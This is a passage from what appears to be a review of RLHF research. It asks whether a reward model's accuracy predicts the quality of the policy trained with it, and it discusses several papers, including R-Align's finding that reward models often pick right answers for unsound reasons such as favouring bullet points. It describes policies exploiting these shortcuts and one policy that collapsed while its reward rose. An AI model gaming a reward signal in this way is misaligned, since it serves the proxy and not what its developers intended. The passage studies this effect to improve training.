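In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers, and saved versions from different points in training. Their accuracy ranged from 49 to 69 percent for relevance, 64 to 77 percent for factuality and 44 to 70 percent for completeness. They then used the saved versions to train three T5 language models, which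 were small and already dated in 2024. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

The evidence doesn't support a general claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than more accurate ones. Three other reward models, rather than people, judged the policies. Their accuracies were 69.6, 77.8 and 70.9 percent, barely higher than those of the best reward models in the experiment, so their mistakes could explain some of the apparent advantage of moderate accuracy. Accuracy also varied with how long the reward model was trained, so the experiment can't separate the effect of higher accuracy from that of greater overconfidence or overfitting.

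Chen and colleagues suggest that the best reward models succeeded by giving more varied rewards, which would match Razin and colleagues' theorem. Their rewards varied more than the most accurate model's for relevance and completeness, but less for factuality. The theorem shows that a less accurate reward model can produce a better policy, but it gives no reason to expect accuracy itself to do harm.

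### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasons, so researchers can check them directly for shortcuts. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two with almost identical accuracies, Qwen3-14B and the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model (RRM-32B), by using each to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

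Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then compared the reasons each reward model gave with reference explanations. In one of the paper's examples, someone describes freezing during a presentation, and a reward model correctly picks the kinder of two replies but says it did so because of the bullet points. Both reward models often made the right choice for an unsound reason:

| Test set | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
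|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Human votes from Chatbot Arena | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The "unsound reasons" columns give the share of correct choices. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers with bullet points, a policy trained with it can write more of them, so an unsound reason matters much more in training than on a fixed set of pairs.

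The researchers also trained new reward models in two ways, rewarding either the right choice alone or the right choice with a sound reason. These are the results for six reward models, with accuracies from HelpSteer3:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Right choice and sound reason | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Trained on choices | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Trained on choices and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
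| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Trained on choices | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Trained on choices and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Training the 14-billion-parameter model on choices alone made it more accurate but worse at giving sound reasons, and the policy trained with it hardly improved. Training the model on reasons as well improved its accuracy, the soundness of its reasons, and the policy.

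Lai and colleagues report that accuracy correlated with policy results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the test set, while the stricter measure correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Among the six reward models in the table, the correlations with the policy's average are much closer, at about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. Most of the reported gap must therefore come from adding RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy but produced a policy that collapsed.

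Accuracy still failed seriously as a predictor, since it gave no sign of the collapse. But one collapse is not enough to establish how often such failures happen, or that unsound reasons caused this one. The reasons a language model writes may not be the ones that determine its choice. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations, usually after being told which answer was right, so scores on the stricter measure partly reflect how closely a model's reasoning resembles Gemini's.

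### How far the results can be reconciled

Many of the conflicting correlations reflect how widely the reward models in each study varied. Malik and colleagues, for example, tested 17 reward models with PPO. Among the nine in the first row of their table, the correlation between benchmark scores and policy results is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Adding the three models trained on reversed preferences raises the correlation to about 0.9, and then adding the five mismatched ones lowers it to about 0.7.

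Accuracy is therefore useful for identifying bad reward models but much less useful for ranking decent ones. The low correlations in *R-Align* fit this pattern because the accuracies on HelpSteer3 were all within about three and a half points of one another. The correlation of 0.77 that Frick and colleagues found is harder to explain, because they deliberately chose strong reward models. Their training method kept the policy close to responses the reward models could score accurately, which may be why modest differences in accuracy still mattered.

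How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy results also depends on the content of the test. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and tested the policies on cultural knowledge in many languages. Accuracy on CARB, where a reward model must pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four, accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation in policy results. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench, accounted for less than 10 percent. The policies were the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes from the test used to measure accuracy.

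This study is hard to reconcile with Malik and colleagues' finding about mismatched models. It used the same starting policy, and its reward models also came from different language models, yet accuracy on CARB predicted the results well. The algorithm may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, which adjusts for the spread of scores, while Malik and colleagues used PPO. If the mismatched reward models trained policies poorly because their scores had a narrow spread, GRPO should have reduced the problem. One could test this by training the same policy with the same reward models under both algorithms and recording the spread of scores for each.
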